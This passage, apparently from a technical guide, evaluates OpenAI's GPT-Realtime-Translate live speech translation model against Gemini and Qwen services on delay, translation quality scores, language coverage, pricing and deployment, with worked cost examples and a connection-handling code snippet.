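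The natural pass mark for level 3 is zero errors, but a small test can't show that the risk is low. If the model makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the 95% confidence level. That upper limit is 5% after 60 correct warnings and 1% after 300. At a clinic that discusses 1,000 doses a month, a 1% error rate would mean ten wrong doses a month, so even a perfect result on 300 recordings wouldn't justify using the model for doses without another check.

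Delay needs its own pass mark, preferably one that covers slow cases as well as typical ones. A support line might require an end delay of under four seconds in half of all turns and under seven seconds in 90%. The developer can adjust these starting numbers by having a few pairs of people hold real conversations through the system and noting when they start talking over the translation.

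## What published tests found

In most published tests, the text from GPT-Realtime-Translate runs about three to five seconds behind the speaker. The model scores roughly as well on translation quality as Google's Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, but it scores worse than two Chinese services when translating between English and Chinese. All these results come from automatic scoring, and nobody appears to have published a human evaluation of the model.

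OpenAI has published no translation scores. Its launch post gave benchmark results for GPT-Realtime-2, including a 15.2% improvement over an earlier model on a test of reasoning about audio. For the translation model, OpenAI offered only examples and a quotation from customers. The evidence therefore comes mainly from two research papers and companies that sell competing services.

### English into German, Japanese and Russian

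Koshkin and colleagues tested the model in mid-2026 alongside their own model, Hikari, and two other commercial services. They streamed English recordings to each service and scored the translated text. Most of the recordings are research talks, but one set is a 90-minute business broadcast and another is five YouTube videos of 10 to 30 minutes each.

The table shows the average lag in seconds, measured as StreamLAAL.

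| Recordings | German: OpenAI | German: Gemini | Japanese: OpenAI | Japanese: Gemini | Russian: OpenAI | Russian: Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference talks, 2025 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Conference talks, 2026 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Business broadcast | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| YouTube videos | 5.2 | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
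| MCIF (research talks) | 4.1 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

OpenAI's model was slower than Gemini in 14 of the 15 comparisons, by at least 1.6 seconds each time. StreamLAAL, the measure used, usually ranks two systems correctly once they differ by a full second, so the result is unlikely to be due to measurement error. OpenAI's model was faster only on the business broadcast into German, by half a second, which is too small a difference to mean much.

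The average delay of 8.7 seconds for the YouTube videos into Japanese stands out. The videos can be translated faster, since Gemini stayed two seconds behind on the same ones. The delay may have grown as each video went on, or one video may have gone badly wrong. The figure is an average over five videos, and Koshkin and colleagues report only one run, so it's unclear which happened. A developer who plans to translate long videos into Japanese should test whether the delay grows.

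These lags include connection and server time, which Koshkin and colleagues estimated from the gap between the last audio sent and the last text received. Across the commercial services, the median gap was about 0.6 seconds, and 90% of gaps were below about one second. Even after subtracting a full second from every OpenAI result, the lag would be 2.7 to 4.2 seconds into German and 3.5 to 7.7 seconds into Japanese.

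The check can underestimate the connection and server delay if a recording ends with a few seconds of silence, because the service can finish most of its work before the audio stops. But Gemini's results also include internet delay, so the connection is unlikely to explain a difference of two or three seconds between the services.

On quality, the result depends on the score. The next table averages the five test sets, giving each equal weight.

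| Into | System | COMET | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | GPT-Realtime-Translate | 0.89 | 36.8 |
| | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | 0.85 | 37.7 |
| | Hikari | 0.80 | 33.9 |
| Japanese | GPT-Realtime-Translate | 0.75 | 27.3 |
| | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | 0.70 | 35.9 |
| | Hikari | 0.63 | 34.0 |
| Russian | GPT-Realtime-Translate | 0.81 | 31.3 |
| | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | 0.80 | 35.8 |
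| | Hikari | 0.72 | 29.5 |

OpenAI's model scored higher than Gemini in 14 of 15 comparisons on COMET, which estimates how well a translation keeps the meaning, but lower in 13 of 15 on BLEU, which counts wording shared with a reference translation. Its COMET lead averages 0.04 or 0.05 in German and Japanese. In Russian the lead is never more than 0.03, and Gemini was 0.01 ahead on the YouTube videos, so a second run might change which model leads in Russian.

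One of Gemini's results also looks like a fault. It scored 26.1 BLEU when translating the 2026 conference talks into German, compared with 36.8 to 43.7 on the other four sets. It translated the same talks into Japanese and Russian without a similar drop. Leaving out the German run increases Gemini's average BLEU lead in German from 0.9 points to 3.6, but hardly changes its COMET average.

For German, Koshkin and colleagues also list results from the 2026 IWSLT competition, taken from the organisers' report. NeMo, a cascade of separate systems, scored higher on COMET than OpenAI's model on the 2026 conference talks (0.93 against 0.90) and on MCIF (0.93 against 0.89). It scored lower on the business broadcast (0.87 against 0.91) and the YouTube videos (0.79 against 0.87). A company that translates only research talks might therefore do better with a cascade, while OpenAI's model scored more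 consistently across different kinds of speech. NeMo's lag ranged from 1.9 to 6.1 seconds, excluding computing time.

### English and Chinese

Deng and colleagues tested the model between 30 October and 1 November 2026 on 11 sets of recordings, seven for translation from English into Chinese and four for the reverse. They used the Microsoft-hosted version labelled 2026-05-06, so their results describe the model as it was at launch.

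Only three of the sets contain long recordings. MCIF has 21 research talks, and RealSI has ten recordings of spontaneous speech in each direction. The table compares the commercial services on these three sets, which most closely resemble real use. Its COMET scores run from 0 to 100, and lag is in seconds.

| Service | MCIF, into Chinese: COMET | Lag | RealSI, into Chinese: COMET | Lag | RealSI, into English: COMET | Lag |
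| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Realtime-Translate | 84.1 | 4.50 | 77.5 | 4.86 | 74.5 | 4.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | 83.1 | 1.98 | 76.3 | 2.24 | 72.2 | 2.06 |
| Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate | 86.6 | 4.07 | 82.2 | 3.69 | 77.5 | 3.56 |
| Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 | 86.2 | 2.51 | 81.7 | 2.78 | 78.0 | 2.82 |

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate and ByteDance's Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 both scored higher than OpenAI's model on all three sets and had a shorter lag. Across all 11 sets, Qwen was faster than OpenAI's model and scored higher on COMET, BLEU and CometKiwi, which needs no reference translation. On this evidence, a developer who needs only English and Chinese has little reason to choose OpenAI's model for its translation quality.

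OpenAI's model scored one to two points higher than Gemini on COMET for the long recordings, but lower on several sets of short clips, including both sets of read-aloud sentences from FLEURS, a standard multilingual collection. It scored higher on CometKiwi in 7 of the 11 sets, although the gap in one of them was an estimated 0.1 points, and lower on BLEU in 10. Gemini was faster on every set.

OpenAI's model lagged by 2.9 to 3.8 seconds on the short clips and 4.2 to 4.9 seconds on the long recordings. The long recordings are the better guide for a lecture or a long call, because short clips tend to understate a live translator's lag.

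Several details of the test count against OpenAI's model, or at least make its results less certain:

- Deng and colleagues sent their requests from mainland China and reached OpenAI's model and Gemini through proxies, so the two Chinese services had an advantage on delay. The proxies probably don't explain OpenAI's long lag, though. Gemini's lag on MCIF was under two seconds in total, even with a proxy in the way.
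- OpenAI's model returned valid results for only part of CoVoST 2, a large collection of short read sentences. Deng and colleagues estimated the rest from the other five systems. If those systems scored 0.3 points lower on the full set than on the same part, for example, OpenAI's model lost 0.3 points too. This works only if the missing clips were about as hard for OpenAI's model as for the others.
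- The server seemed to be overloaded during the CoVoST 2 test into Chinese, so they subtracted about 0.54 seconds from the measured lag. Users would have experienced the longer delay.
- The Chinese output contained English punctuation. A Chinese reader can follow it easily, but BLEU treats an English comma as a mistake. It compares Chinese text mostly character by character, in sequences of one to four, so one wrong comma in the middle of a sentence can spoil up to ten sequences (1 + 2 + 3 + 4).

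Punctuation can't explain the whole BLEU result. When translating into English, where the problem shouldn't arise, OpenAI's model still had the lowest BLEU score of the six systems on three of the four sets.

GPT-Realtime-Translate's worst results are the estimated ones on CoVoST 2. For translation into English, it scored about 65.8 on COMET, close to Gemini's 66.0 but well below the 79.0 for Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate. Perhaps models built for a continuous stream perform badly on single sentences without context. Developers whose applications send short, separate recordings should test for this before relying on the better results for talks.

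### Where the two papers agree and disagree

The model has a COMET score of 0.89 for translation into German in one paper and 84.1 out of 100 for translation into Chinese in another. These scores don't show that it translates better into German. Deng and colleagues used a scoring model called wmt22-comet-da, while Koshkin and colleagues cite a different one, xCOMET, so multiplying 0.89 by 100 doesn't make the two scores comparable. It is safer to compare services within one table, for the same recordings and language.

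The delay measurements are easier to compare, because both papers used StreamLAAL for long recordings. On MCIF talks, OpenAI's model lagged by 4.1 seconds when translating into German, 4.4 into Russian, and 4.5 into both Japanese and Chinese. Gemini lagged by about 2.0 seconds in all four languages. The two teams used different connections and different copies of OpenAI's model, so their agreement on the long lag is good evidence that the model itself causes it.

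The conflict between the BLEU and COMET results is harder to resolve. On the 2025 conference talks translated into Japanese, Hikari scored higher on BLEU (44.6 to 31.5), but OpenAI's model scored higher on COMET (0.76 to 0.66). Koshkin and colleagues suspect that their training method made Hikari translate rather literally. Literal translations can share many words with the reference and still read awkwardly, which lowers their COMET scores. OpenAI's model may rephrase more freely.

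COMET is probably the better guide, since Deng and colleagues cite earlier research in which scores of this type matched human judgments more often than BLEU did. But a low BLEU score can also mean that a translation leaves things out, which COMET can miss. A system that is four seconds behind might drop a phrase to catch up, so bilingual reviewers of this model should check for missing phrases as well as wrong ones.

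Both teams included their own models in the comparison, which is a reason for caution about the rankings of Hikari and Babelfish. There is much less reason for caution about how OpenAI's model ranks against Gemini, because neither team had anything to gain from that result. Koshkin and colleagues say their BLEU results don't show that Hikari is better overall. Babelfish came first on COMET in 10 of 11 sets with a lag of 1.5 to 2.2 seconds, but that lag was simulated, so it can't be compared with the 4.5 seconds that OpenAI's model took over a real connection.

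The papers also cover few of the model's output languages. Neither tested translation into Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, Korean, Hindi, Indonesian or Vietnamese. Almost all the long recordings are in English, and none is a two-way phone call. No one in either test spoke German, so neither test covers the German customer's call about the faulty pump.

### How far behind the voice is

Both papers scored the translated text, but a caller hears the speech, which usually comes later than the text. VoiceFrom, a competitor, appears to have published the only timing of this model's speech. It compared the model with its own service, Google Meet, LiveVoice and Palabra in eight language pairs. The median time between hearing a phrase and starting to speak its translation was 5.4 seconds for OpenAI's model and 7.3 seconds for VoiceFrom's service.

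VoiceFrom had no commercial reason to make OpenAI's model look faster than its own, which makes the 5.4-second figure more believable. But its description of the ranking is confusing because it calls both OpenAI's model and Google Meet the fastest. The 5.4 seconds also fits the research papers well, because if the text is about 4.5 seconds behind, the voice could plausibly add another second.

The gap between text and voice can be larger than that. Xue and colleagues found that the speech from Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 was 5.3 seconds behind when it translated conference talks into Chinese. Deng and colleagues found that the same service's text was only 2.5 to 2.8 seconds behind on long recordings into Chinese. The recordings and methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how misleading a text result can be for a voice application.

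On a call, the delay applies in both directions. If the translated voice finishes 5.4 seconds after each speaker does, a customer who asks whether the pump is under warranty hears nothing for nearly 11 seconds, even if the engineer answers as soon as the translated question ends. People can get used to this, but someone who doesn't expect it may think the line has gone dead.

VoiceFrom used a language model to mark errors and reported that its premium service was more accurate than OpenAI's model in six of the eight pairs. It also found that the services differed much more in accuracy than in delay. These results deserve some suspicion because VoiceFrom was testing its own product, especially since it relied on automatic scoring. However, it has released the testing software, so developers can repeat the comparison on other recordings.

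No one has published a score for how natural GPT-Realtime-Translate's voice sounds, and Google has not published one for its own model either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) describes tests for choppy audio, changes in the voice during a session, translation quality and delay, but gives no results.

*SimulS2ST-Omni* reports that human listeners ranked three rival systems (the paper's own, Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 and Seamless-Streaming) in the same order as the automatic scores did. This gives mild support to automatic scores in general, but the study did not include OpenAI's model.

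Another comparison, Slator's *Language Quality Assessment of AI Translated Captions*, came too early to include GPT-Realtime-Translate. It assessed five captioning products, including Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Zoom, on accuracy and on whether captions flicker as the software rewrites them. GPT-Realtime-Translate should do well on flicker because it never changes text it has already sent.

### A rival's test of everyday conversation

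Research talks are a poor test of how well a model translates casual conversation. When Gradium, which sells a competing translation service, launched Gradium Translate, it compared its models with OpenAI's and Gemini on its own recordings of everyday conversation in English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese.

Averaged over all the language pairs, the delay was 3.6 seconds for OpenAI's model, 3.0 for Gradium's and 2.9 for Gemini. Gradium doesn't explain how it calculated these figures, so they can't be compared closely with those in the research papers. Gradium's test and the papers both found OpenAI's model slower than Gemini. The gap was smaller in Gradium's test, which might be because it used shorter sentences or languages with more similar word order.

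On accuracy, Gradium reports that its model beat OpenAI's on BLEU and was comparable on MetricX. MetricX is a score from a Google model trained on human ratings, so it measures much the same thing as COMET. Again, OpenAI's model compares less favorably on scores that count matching words, such as BLEU, than on scores that estimate meaning.

Gradium's service did much worse when somebody else ran the test. Koshkin and colleagues included it in their English-to-German comparison, where its average results over the five sets were well below those of OpenAI's model:

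| Service | BLEU | COMET | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Realtime-Translate | 36.8 | 0.89 | 4.3 s |
| Gradium s2s-translate | 25.0 | 0.74 | 4.5 s |

The two tests could both be right, since Gradium's model may be good at everyday conversation and bad at research talks full of technical terms. But Gradium chose the recordings for its test and keeps them private, so outsiders can't check whether they suit its model. Its result gives developers a reason to test conversational speech, but they can't rely on it as a ranking.

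### OpenAI's customer evidence

Only one figure in OpenAI's launch post appears to measure the translation model. BolnaAI reported word error rates 12.5% lower than with other models for Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. OpenAI doesn't describe the recordings, name the other models or give the error rates.

Without those rates, the size of the improvement is unclear. If the next-best model got 20% of words wrong, a relative reduction of 12.5% would lower that to 17.5%, while a reduction of 12.5 percentage points would lower it to 7.5%.

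More importantly, the figure probably comes from a test of GPT-Realtime-Whisper, the model named on BolnaAI's website. That fits the rest of the quotation in OpenAI's post, which mentions "lower fallback rates" and "higher task completion". These are ways to judge an automated phone agent and have little to do with interpreting. Tamil and Telugu also aren't among the 13 output languages in OpenAI's sample code, so the test probably didn't measure translations into them.

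The other customer examples in the launch post are even less informative. Deutsche Telekom was still testing the model, and Vimeo contributed a demonstration video. Both examples show that large companies were interested in May 2026, but neither includes a measurement of quality or delay. They are much less useful than either research paper for choosing a translation service.

### Claims of a delay under one second

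Some websites advertise much shorter delays than researchers measured. BibiGPT's *OpenAI Realtime Translate API* advertises "sub-second latency", and its *best ai realtime translation tools* puts the delay at about 0.8 seconds from the first spoken word to the translated output. That ranking, which includes BibiGPT's own product, cites OpenAI's release notes and press coverage, but OpenAI's launch post gives no such figure.

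The claim is wrong by several seconds as a description of normal use. The lowest average lag for this model in either research paper is 2.87 seconds, for text, on short clips. At 150 words a minute, a person says two words in 0.8 seconds, which is rarely enough to begin a reliable translation into a language with a different word order. A single greeting might conceivably come out in under a second, because the time to the first output can be shorter than the average lag.

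The claim may describe the connection's delay rather than the model's. The 0.6 seconds that Koshkin and colleagues measured at the end of their recordings is below one second, but it includes only network and server delay after the model has heard everything. Google is more careful about its own product, promising in *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* a translation "just a few seconds behind the speaker", which matches the measurements. A similar description would fit OpenAI's model, though its delay is a few seconds longer.

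## Comparing it with other live translation services

Gemini's shorter delay is a good reason to consider it, but a developer also needs to know which languages a service can speak, whether it accepts a glossary, what it costs and where it runs. The table compares GPT-Realtime-Translate on these points with Google's Gemini 3.5 Live Translate and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate.

| | GPT-Realtime-Translate | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate |
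| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input languages | More than 70 | 76 | 60 |
| Spoken output languages | 13 | 76 | 29 |
| Text output languages | 13 | 76 | 60 |
| Speaker's voice | Adapts to tone and pitch | Imitates it, with known faults | Clones it, or uses a voice prepared in advance |
| Glossary | No | No | Yes in the previous version, probably in this one |
| Written instructions | No | No | None listed |
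| Price per minute | $0.034 | About $0.037 | About $0.026 (unconfirmed) |
| Status | Released May 2026 | Public preview | Released September 2026 |
| Where it runs | OpenAI, with EU data residency; three Microsoft regions | Google, with "global" as the only location | Alibaba Cloud, in mainland China or internationally |
| Date of information | November 2026 | August 2026 or later; price undated | November 2026; price from September |

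ByteDance's Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 also did well in the English and Chinese tests. Gradium, Palabra and VoiceFrom sell competing services. Anyone considering one of them should first get its language list, price and data terms in writing.

### Which languages each service can speak

Google has the widest choice by far. The list in Google's *Live translation with Gemini Live API* has 78 entries, but two are for Chinese and two for Portuguese, so it covers 76 languages. Google doesn't separate input from output languages. If every combination works, two people can hold a conversation in

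76 × 75 ÷ 2 = 2,850 language pairs,

compared with 78 pairs for OpenAI's model. The list includes all 13 of OpenAI's output languages. It also has separate codes for Brazilian and European Portuguese, and for simplified and traditional Chinese, which OpenAI's sample code lacks.

The two research papers tested Gemini in only a few languages, so a long list of supported languages doesn't mean that all of them work well. Zulu or Lao could be much worse than German. A developer who needs one of the smaller languages should have a native speaker test the translation before planning around it.

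Alibaba's model accepts speech in 60 languages, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Speech-to-speech overview*. It produces speech in 29 of them, including Arabic, Polish, Turkish and all of OpenAI's 13, which allows 406 pairs for spoken conversation. The other 31 have text output only, so a Ukrainian speaker could read translated captions at a conference but couldn't hear a translation on a call. Cantonese is also text only, but Google doesn't offer it at all.

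Gemini also lets developers choose how to handle speech that is already in the target language, while OpenAI lists no equivalent setting. By default, Gemini stays silent, so if a German colleague switches to English during a meeting, an English-speaking listener hears the original voice without an echo. The developer can also make Gemini repeat such speech, so that a remote listener gets the whole meeting on one channel. Google warns that background noise can add unwanted sounds in this mode.

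Google also warns that heavy accents, similar languages and quick switches between languages can confuse Gemini's language detection, but expects this to affect only the source transcript, not the translation. The previous version of Alibaba's model lets developers set the source language, which defaults to English. This setting could help when two languages sound alike, but a developer building a German support line, for example, could easily forget to change it.

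### Company terms and speakers' voices

Only Alibaba documents a way to tell a translation model which terms to use. Alibaba Cloud's *Real-time audio and video translation*, a guide to the previous version, Qwen3.5-LiveTranslate, describes "hotwords", which pair a source term with its translation. The pump manufacturer could send this message at the start of a call:

```json
{
  "type": "session.update",
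  "session": {
    "translation": {
      "language": "en",
      "corpus": {
        "phrases": { "Gleitringdichtung": "mechanical seal" }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

This should make the model use "mechanical seal", the term in the spare-parts catalogue, in both the speech and the captions. Alibaba points developers to the same guide for both versions, so Qwen3.8 probably accepts hotwords too. A test should include the plural, *Gleitringdichtungen*, because Alibaba doesn't explain whether one entry covers every form of a word.

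Like OpenAI's model, Gemini accepts only audio and doesn't support instructions or software tools, so switching to Google won't fix a product name that OpenAI's model keeps getting wrong.

Alibaba also sells general speech models that can translate, such as Qwen3.5-Omni. Developers can give this model terminology and background in a written prompt, much as they can with OpenAI's voice agents. Alibaba recommends LiveTranslate for ready-made translation. Developers who try the general model should check that it translates questions rather than answering them.

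Alibaba's translation model can use images as well as sound. A program can send it video frames, and Alibaba says that lip movements, gestures and on-screen text help the model handle noise and ambiguous words. At a lecture, a slide showing "Jana Kowalczyk" might help it get the speaker's name right. This wouldn't help with an ordinary phone call, which has no video.

*阿里千问发布同声传译大模型 Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate，支持原文译文同帧同出* (杨, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8 can now separate speakers as they talk, show the original text alongside the translation, and use earlier parts of a conversation to interpret names and terms. Separating speakers could save money on panel discussions. With OpenAI's model, an organiser who wants captions labelled by speaker needs 20 sessions for four panellists and five languages. If Alibaba's feature works well on a mixed feed, five sessions would be enough.

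All three services try to preserve something of the speaker's voice. Google acknowledges that Gemini's imitated voice can change after a long pause, have the wrong gender, or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession. The last problem shouldn't arise on the pump call, because each session carries only one person. The voice might still change after a pause, since each person is silent while the other talks.

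According to the guide to Qwen3.5, the model can clone the speaker's voice once at the start, clone it again before each response, or use a voice the developer prepared earlier. Alibaba recommends cloning once for a single speaker and repeatedly for a group. A prepared voice would let a company sound the same on every call, which OpenAI's model can't do. With live cloning, listeners hear a standard voice until the clone is ready, so the voice may change shortly after the call begins.

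### Converting token prices into minutes

OpenAI charges by the minute, but Google and Alibaba charge by the token. Google counts 25 audio tokens a second, or 1,500 a minute, and charges $3.50 per million for input and $21 per million for output. A minute of speech translated into a minute of speech therefore costs

1,500 × $3.50 ÷ 1,000,000 + 1,500 × $21 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00525 + $0.0315 = $0.03675.

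Google's paid tier costs 8% more than OpenAI's model. Google also has a free tier, but it uses data from that tier to improve its products. The free tier is fine for testing with made-up sentences, but the paid tier is better for real customer calls.

Alibaba's price is less certain. The company charges $7.50 per million tokens of incoming audio and $30 per million of outgoing audio in Singapore, and less in Beijing, according to Le Fil IA's *Qwen publie Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate, un modèle d'interprétation en temps réel* (2026). The article estimates about $1.54 for an hour of speech in and out. AI agents wrote it from another site's report, and Le Fil IA published it without a human check, so the prices are worth confirming with Alibaba.

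The $1.54 does at least make sense. Qwen's *Pay-as-you-go pricing for API usage* lists about 7 tokens per second of input and 12.5 per second of output for Qwen3.5-Omni. At those rates, an hour costs

7 × 3,600 × $7.50 ÷ 1,000,000 + 12.5 × 3,600 × $30 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.19 + $1.35 = $1.54.

But those rates are for a different model. Another Qwen model uses 25 tokens per second of input, which would bring the cost of an hour to $2.03, almost the same as OpenAI's $2.04. The estimate also leaves out the translated text, which costs $20 per million tokens. An hour of speech might produce 12,000 text tokens, which would add 24 cents if Alibaba charges for the text as well as the speech.

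Both rivals could cost less for a conversation than their per-minute prices suggest, because they may charge for output only while the translated voice is speaking. In the 30-minute pump call, only about half the audio in each session is speech. The table shows what the call would cost if the services charge for output that way, and if they charge for it the whole time.

| Service | Output charged throughout | Output charged only during speech |
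| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Realtime-Translate | $2.04 | $2.04 |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | $2.21 | $1.26 |
| Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate, at $1.54 an hour | $1.54 | $0.86 |

Google's published rates don't show which column applies, because a model could send silence as audio. The bill for one test call would show which is correct. For most businesses, a difference of about a dollar per half hour matters less than a mistranslated price or a missed sentence.

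### Release status and switching services

Gemini 3.5 Live Translate is still in preview. Google first offered it to developers through its Gemini Live API and to everyone through the Google Translate app on Android and iOS, so anyone with a phone can try it without writing code. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* lists an August 2026 preview release for business customers, with "global" as the only location. A company that must keep its data in Europe should ask Google what "global" means, or use OpenAI's EU option.

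Alibaba released Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate on 19 September, as Yicai's *同声传译大模型Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate正式发布* (2026) reported. Alibaba puts the model's average lag at 2.3 seconds, shorter than the lag Deng and colleagues measured on long recordings. The guide to the previous version gives separate connection addresses for mainland China and the rest of the world. It also lists a dated version of the model, which developers can keep using while they test an update. OpenAI doesn't offer a dated version of its translator.

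Code written for one service won't work unchanged with another. Google expects audio at 16 kHz in chunks of 100 milliseconds, whereas OpenAI uses 24 kHz and recommends chunks of 200 milliseconds. A phone system that converts call audio for OpenAI would have to convert it differently for Google. Both companies issue short-lived tokens for browsers, but Google lets the developer lock the target language into the token. The token in Google's example can be used only once, whereas an OpenAI client secret can open several sessions.

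Keeping the code that handles each provider separate from the rest of the application lets the developer run the same test recordings through two services, and switch if a provider changes a preview or shuts down a model at short notice.

### Running a model on the organisation's own computers

Organisations that can't send audio to any of these companies, or that want to keep one version of a model for years, can download an open model and run it themselves if its licence allows their use. However, the open models cover very few languages.

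| Model | Languages | Output | Parameters | Memory for the model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Babelfish | English to Chinese, Chinese to English | Text | About 30 billion | About 60 GB |
| Hikari | English to German, Japanese or Russian | Text | 0.76 billion | About 1.5 GB |

The memory figures assume that each parameter, a number the model learned in training, takes up two bytes. Babelfish uses only about 3 billion parameters for each piece of text, which saves computing time, but the computer still has to hold all 30 billion in memory. This requires a data-centre graphics card with 80 GB of memory, or several smaller cards. The model also needs working memory for the latest 24 seconds of speech and up to 256 tokens of earlier translation.

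Hikari is much easier to run. Koshkin and colleagues found that one Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre card, could handle up to ten streams in real time. Hikari translates only from English, though. On the pump call, it could produce Japanese captions for an English-speaking customer, but it couldn't translate what the German customer or the Japanese engineer said.

Tencent has released another open model for Chinese and English, Hy-SimulMT, which TechNode's *Tencent open-sources AI model for real-time Chinese-English interpretation* (2026) covered in October. Babelfish scored higher than Hy-SimulMT on COMET on all 11 of Deng and colleagues' test sets. But Deng and colleagues made Babelfish, and Hy-SimulMT scored higher on BLEU on eight of the sets, so an organisation that can run either model has reason to try both.

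People who need to hear the translation have fewer options. An organisation could run a speech synthesiser on the same computer to read the text aloud, but this would add delay and another program to maintain. If the languages and licence fit its needs, it could also consider Hibiki, a research model that Deng and colleagues describe as producing speech as well as text.

An organisation that hosts a model itself controls where the audio goes and how long it stays there. The model doesn't change unless someone replaces it, and the supplier can't shut it down. The organisation can also train it further. Deng and colleagues built Babelfish with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. A company could try this with its own product terms, but its training examples would need suitable timing as well as correct translations. Otherwise the model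 might learn the right words but start speaking too early.

Saving money is a weaker reason. Ten streams cost $20.40 an hour through OpenAI, so a busy server running Hikari could be cheaper. But suppose the server costs $2,500 a month, including power and maintenance. The organisation would need about 1,225 session hours a month before hosting cost less than OpenAI's service:

$2,500 ÷ $2.04 = 1,225 hours.

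An eight-hour conference in Hikari's three languages uses only 24 hours of translation. An organisation that translates a few events a month would be paying mainly for privacy and control. It would also need someone available to fix the server if it failed shortly before a speech.

### What a human interpreter offers

Human interpreters cost far more than any of these models. Their fees vary with the country, language and type of work. Simultaneous interpreting is tiring, so two people normally take turns over a full day. At a hypothetical $800 a day each, they would cost $1,600 for one target language, compared with $16.32 for eight hours of GPT-Realtime-Translate. Even at a quarter of that rate, the interpreters would cost almost 25 times as much.

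For business calls, the cost of mistakes may matter more than the fee. Suppose a telephone interpreter charges $1 a minute and the pump manufacturer has 1,000 half-hour calls a month. The interpreter would cost $30,000 a month and OpenAI's model $2,040, so the model would save $27,960. If the model got 20 prices wrong a month and the interpreter got none wrong, the saving would cover an average loss of up to $1,398 per error.

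A customer who hears fifty thousand euros instead of fifteen thousand may cancel the order. Human interpreters also mishear numbers, so a company should confirm prices in writing whether it uses an interpreter or a live translation service.

Human interpreters can prepare for an event and ask for clarification, but GPT-Realtime-Translate can't do either. An organiser can send interpreters the agenda, the slides and a list of names a week ahead, and they can ask what unfamiliar terms mean. During a call, an interpreter can stop and ask whether the speaker said fifteen or fifty. Even a translation service with a glossary helps only with the terms someone has entered.

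An interpreter can also answer for their work. The client knows who did it, can agree on confidentiality and responsibility in a contract, and can ask why the interpreter chose a phrase. With a model, the business has a recording and a transcript if it kept them, but no one who can explain the wording. The business should decide before launch who will deal with a customer who acted on a wrong translation.

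A conference might hire interpreters for the opening speech and the contract negotiations, and use a model for small workshops that would otherwise have no translation.

### Four choices

For the pump manufacturer's support line, Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate is the first service to test if the company may send customer calls to Alibaba. It speaks German and Japanese, and it probably accepts the catalogue's terms as hotwords. If the calls must stay in Europe, OpenAI's model with EU data residency is the better fit, along with written confirmation of prices and part names. If neither restriction applies, Gemini is worth testing because its shorter delay could remove about four seconds from each question and answer. The company should base its choice on how well the services translate its own German recordings.

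For a public conference stream from English into five languages, cost hardly affects the choice, since an eight-hour day is $81.60 with OpenAI, about $88 with Google's Gemini and perhaps $62 with Alibaba. An audience can tolerate a few extra seconds of delay more easily than two people on a call, so OpenAI's model is a reasonable choice for German and Japanese, where it scored higher than Gemini on COMET. For Chinese, Alibaba's model did better in both quality and delay. OpenAI is not an option for an audience that needs Polish or Arabic, and Gemini is the only one of the three that is an option for spoken Ukrainian. The organiser can use different services for different languages, since each language needs its own session.

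The clinic with a Tamil-speaking patient can't use OpenAI's model for the whole conversation, because Tamil isn't one of its 13 output languages. Alibaba doesn't list Tamil even as text. Google lists it for translation in either direction, so two Gemini sessions could cover the whole conversation, and a ten-minute call would cost at most about 74 cents. The clinic should use the paid tier and have a Tamil speaker test it on appointments and directions first. Conversations about doses or diagnoses need a qualified interpreter, as do calls in Somali, which none of the three services lists as an output language.

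When a meeting's audio may not leave the organisation, the choice of service depends mostly on the languages spoken. If a board speaks English and Chinese, Babelfish can show captions in both directions from a server in the building. If the board speaks English and some members need German, Hikari can caption the English in German, but it can't translate replies in German, so the board needs an interpreter in the room for those. The board should also check its meeting software before buying a server, because the video-call program may itself send the audio to an outside company.

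## Running it with real users

The two people on a translated call often can't tell when the translation fails, because neither speaks the other's language. If the engineer hears nothing for ten seconds, the German customer may have stopped talking, the translation may be late, or the connection may have dropped. The application has to work out which it is and tell both people.

### Dropped connections, growing delays and overload

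When a connection drops mid-sentence, the listener misses the words spoken during the outage and any earlier words whose translation hasn't played yet. If the translated voice runs 5.4 seconds behind, those earlier words number about 13. OpenAI tells developers to test reconnecting, but its guide describes no way to resume a translation session, so the application has to open a new one.

On a call, the simplest remedy is to ask the speaker to repeat the last sentence. At a lecture, a server can keep the latest ten seconds of audio and send it to the new session first. The audience may hear a few words twice, and the translation runs ten seconds further behind until the speaker takes a break and the server can skip part of the silence.

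Some drops produce no error message. In *Firefox + Realtime API (WebRTC)* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported on 11 May that a GPT-Realtime-2 session in Firefox dropped 41 seconds after connecting. According to the opening post, the same code ran for more than five minutes in Chrome and Edge. Both reports are about voice agents, but translation in a browser also uses WebRTC, so Firefox deserves its own test. A web page can watch the connection itself:

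```javascript
call.onconnectionstatechange = () => {
  const state = call.connectionState;
  if (state === "connected") showNotice("");
  if (state === "disconnected") showNotice("Reconnecting...");
  if (state === "failed") {
    showNotice("Translation unavailable");
    openNewSession();
  }
};
```

`showNotice` and `openNewSession` are the developer's own functions. A disconnected call can recover by itself within seconds, but a failed one needs a new session, and a new client secret if the old one has expired.

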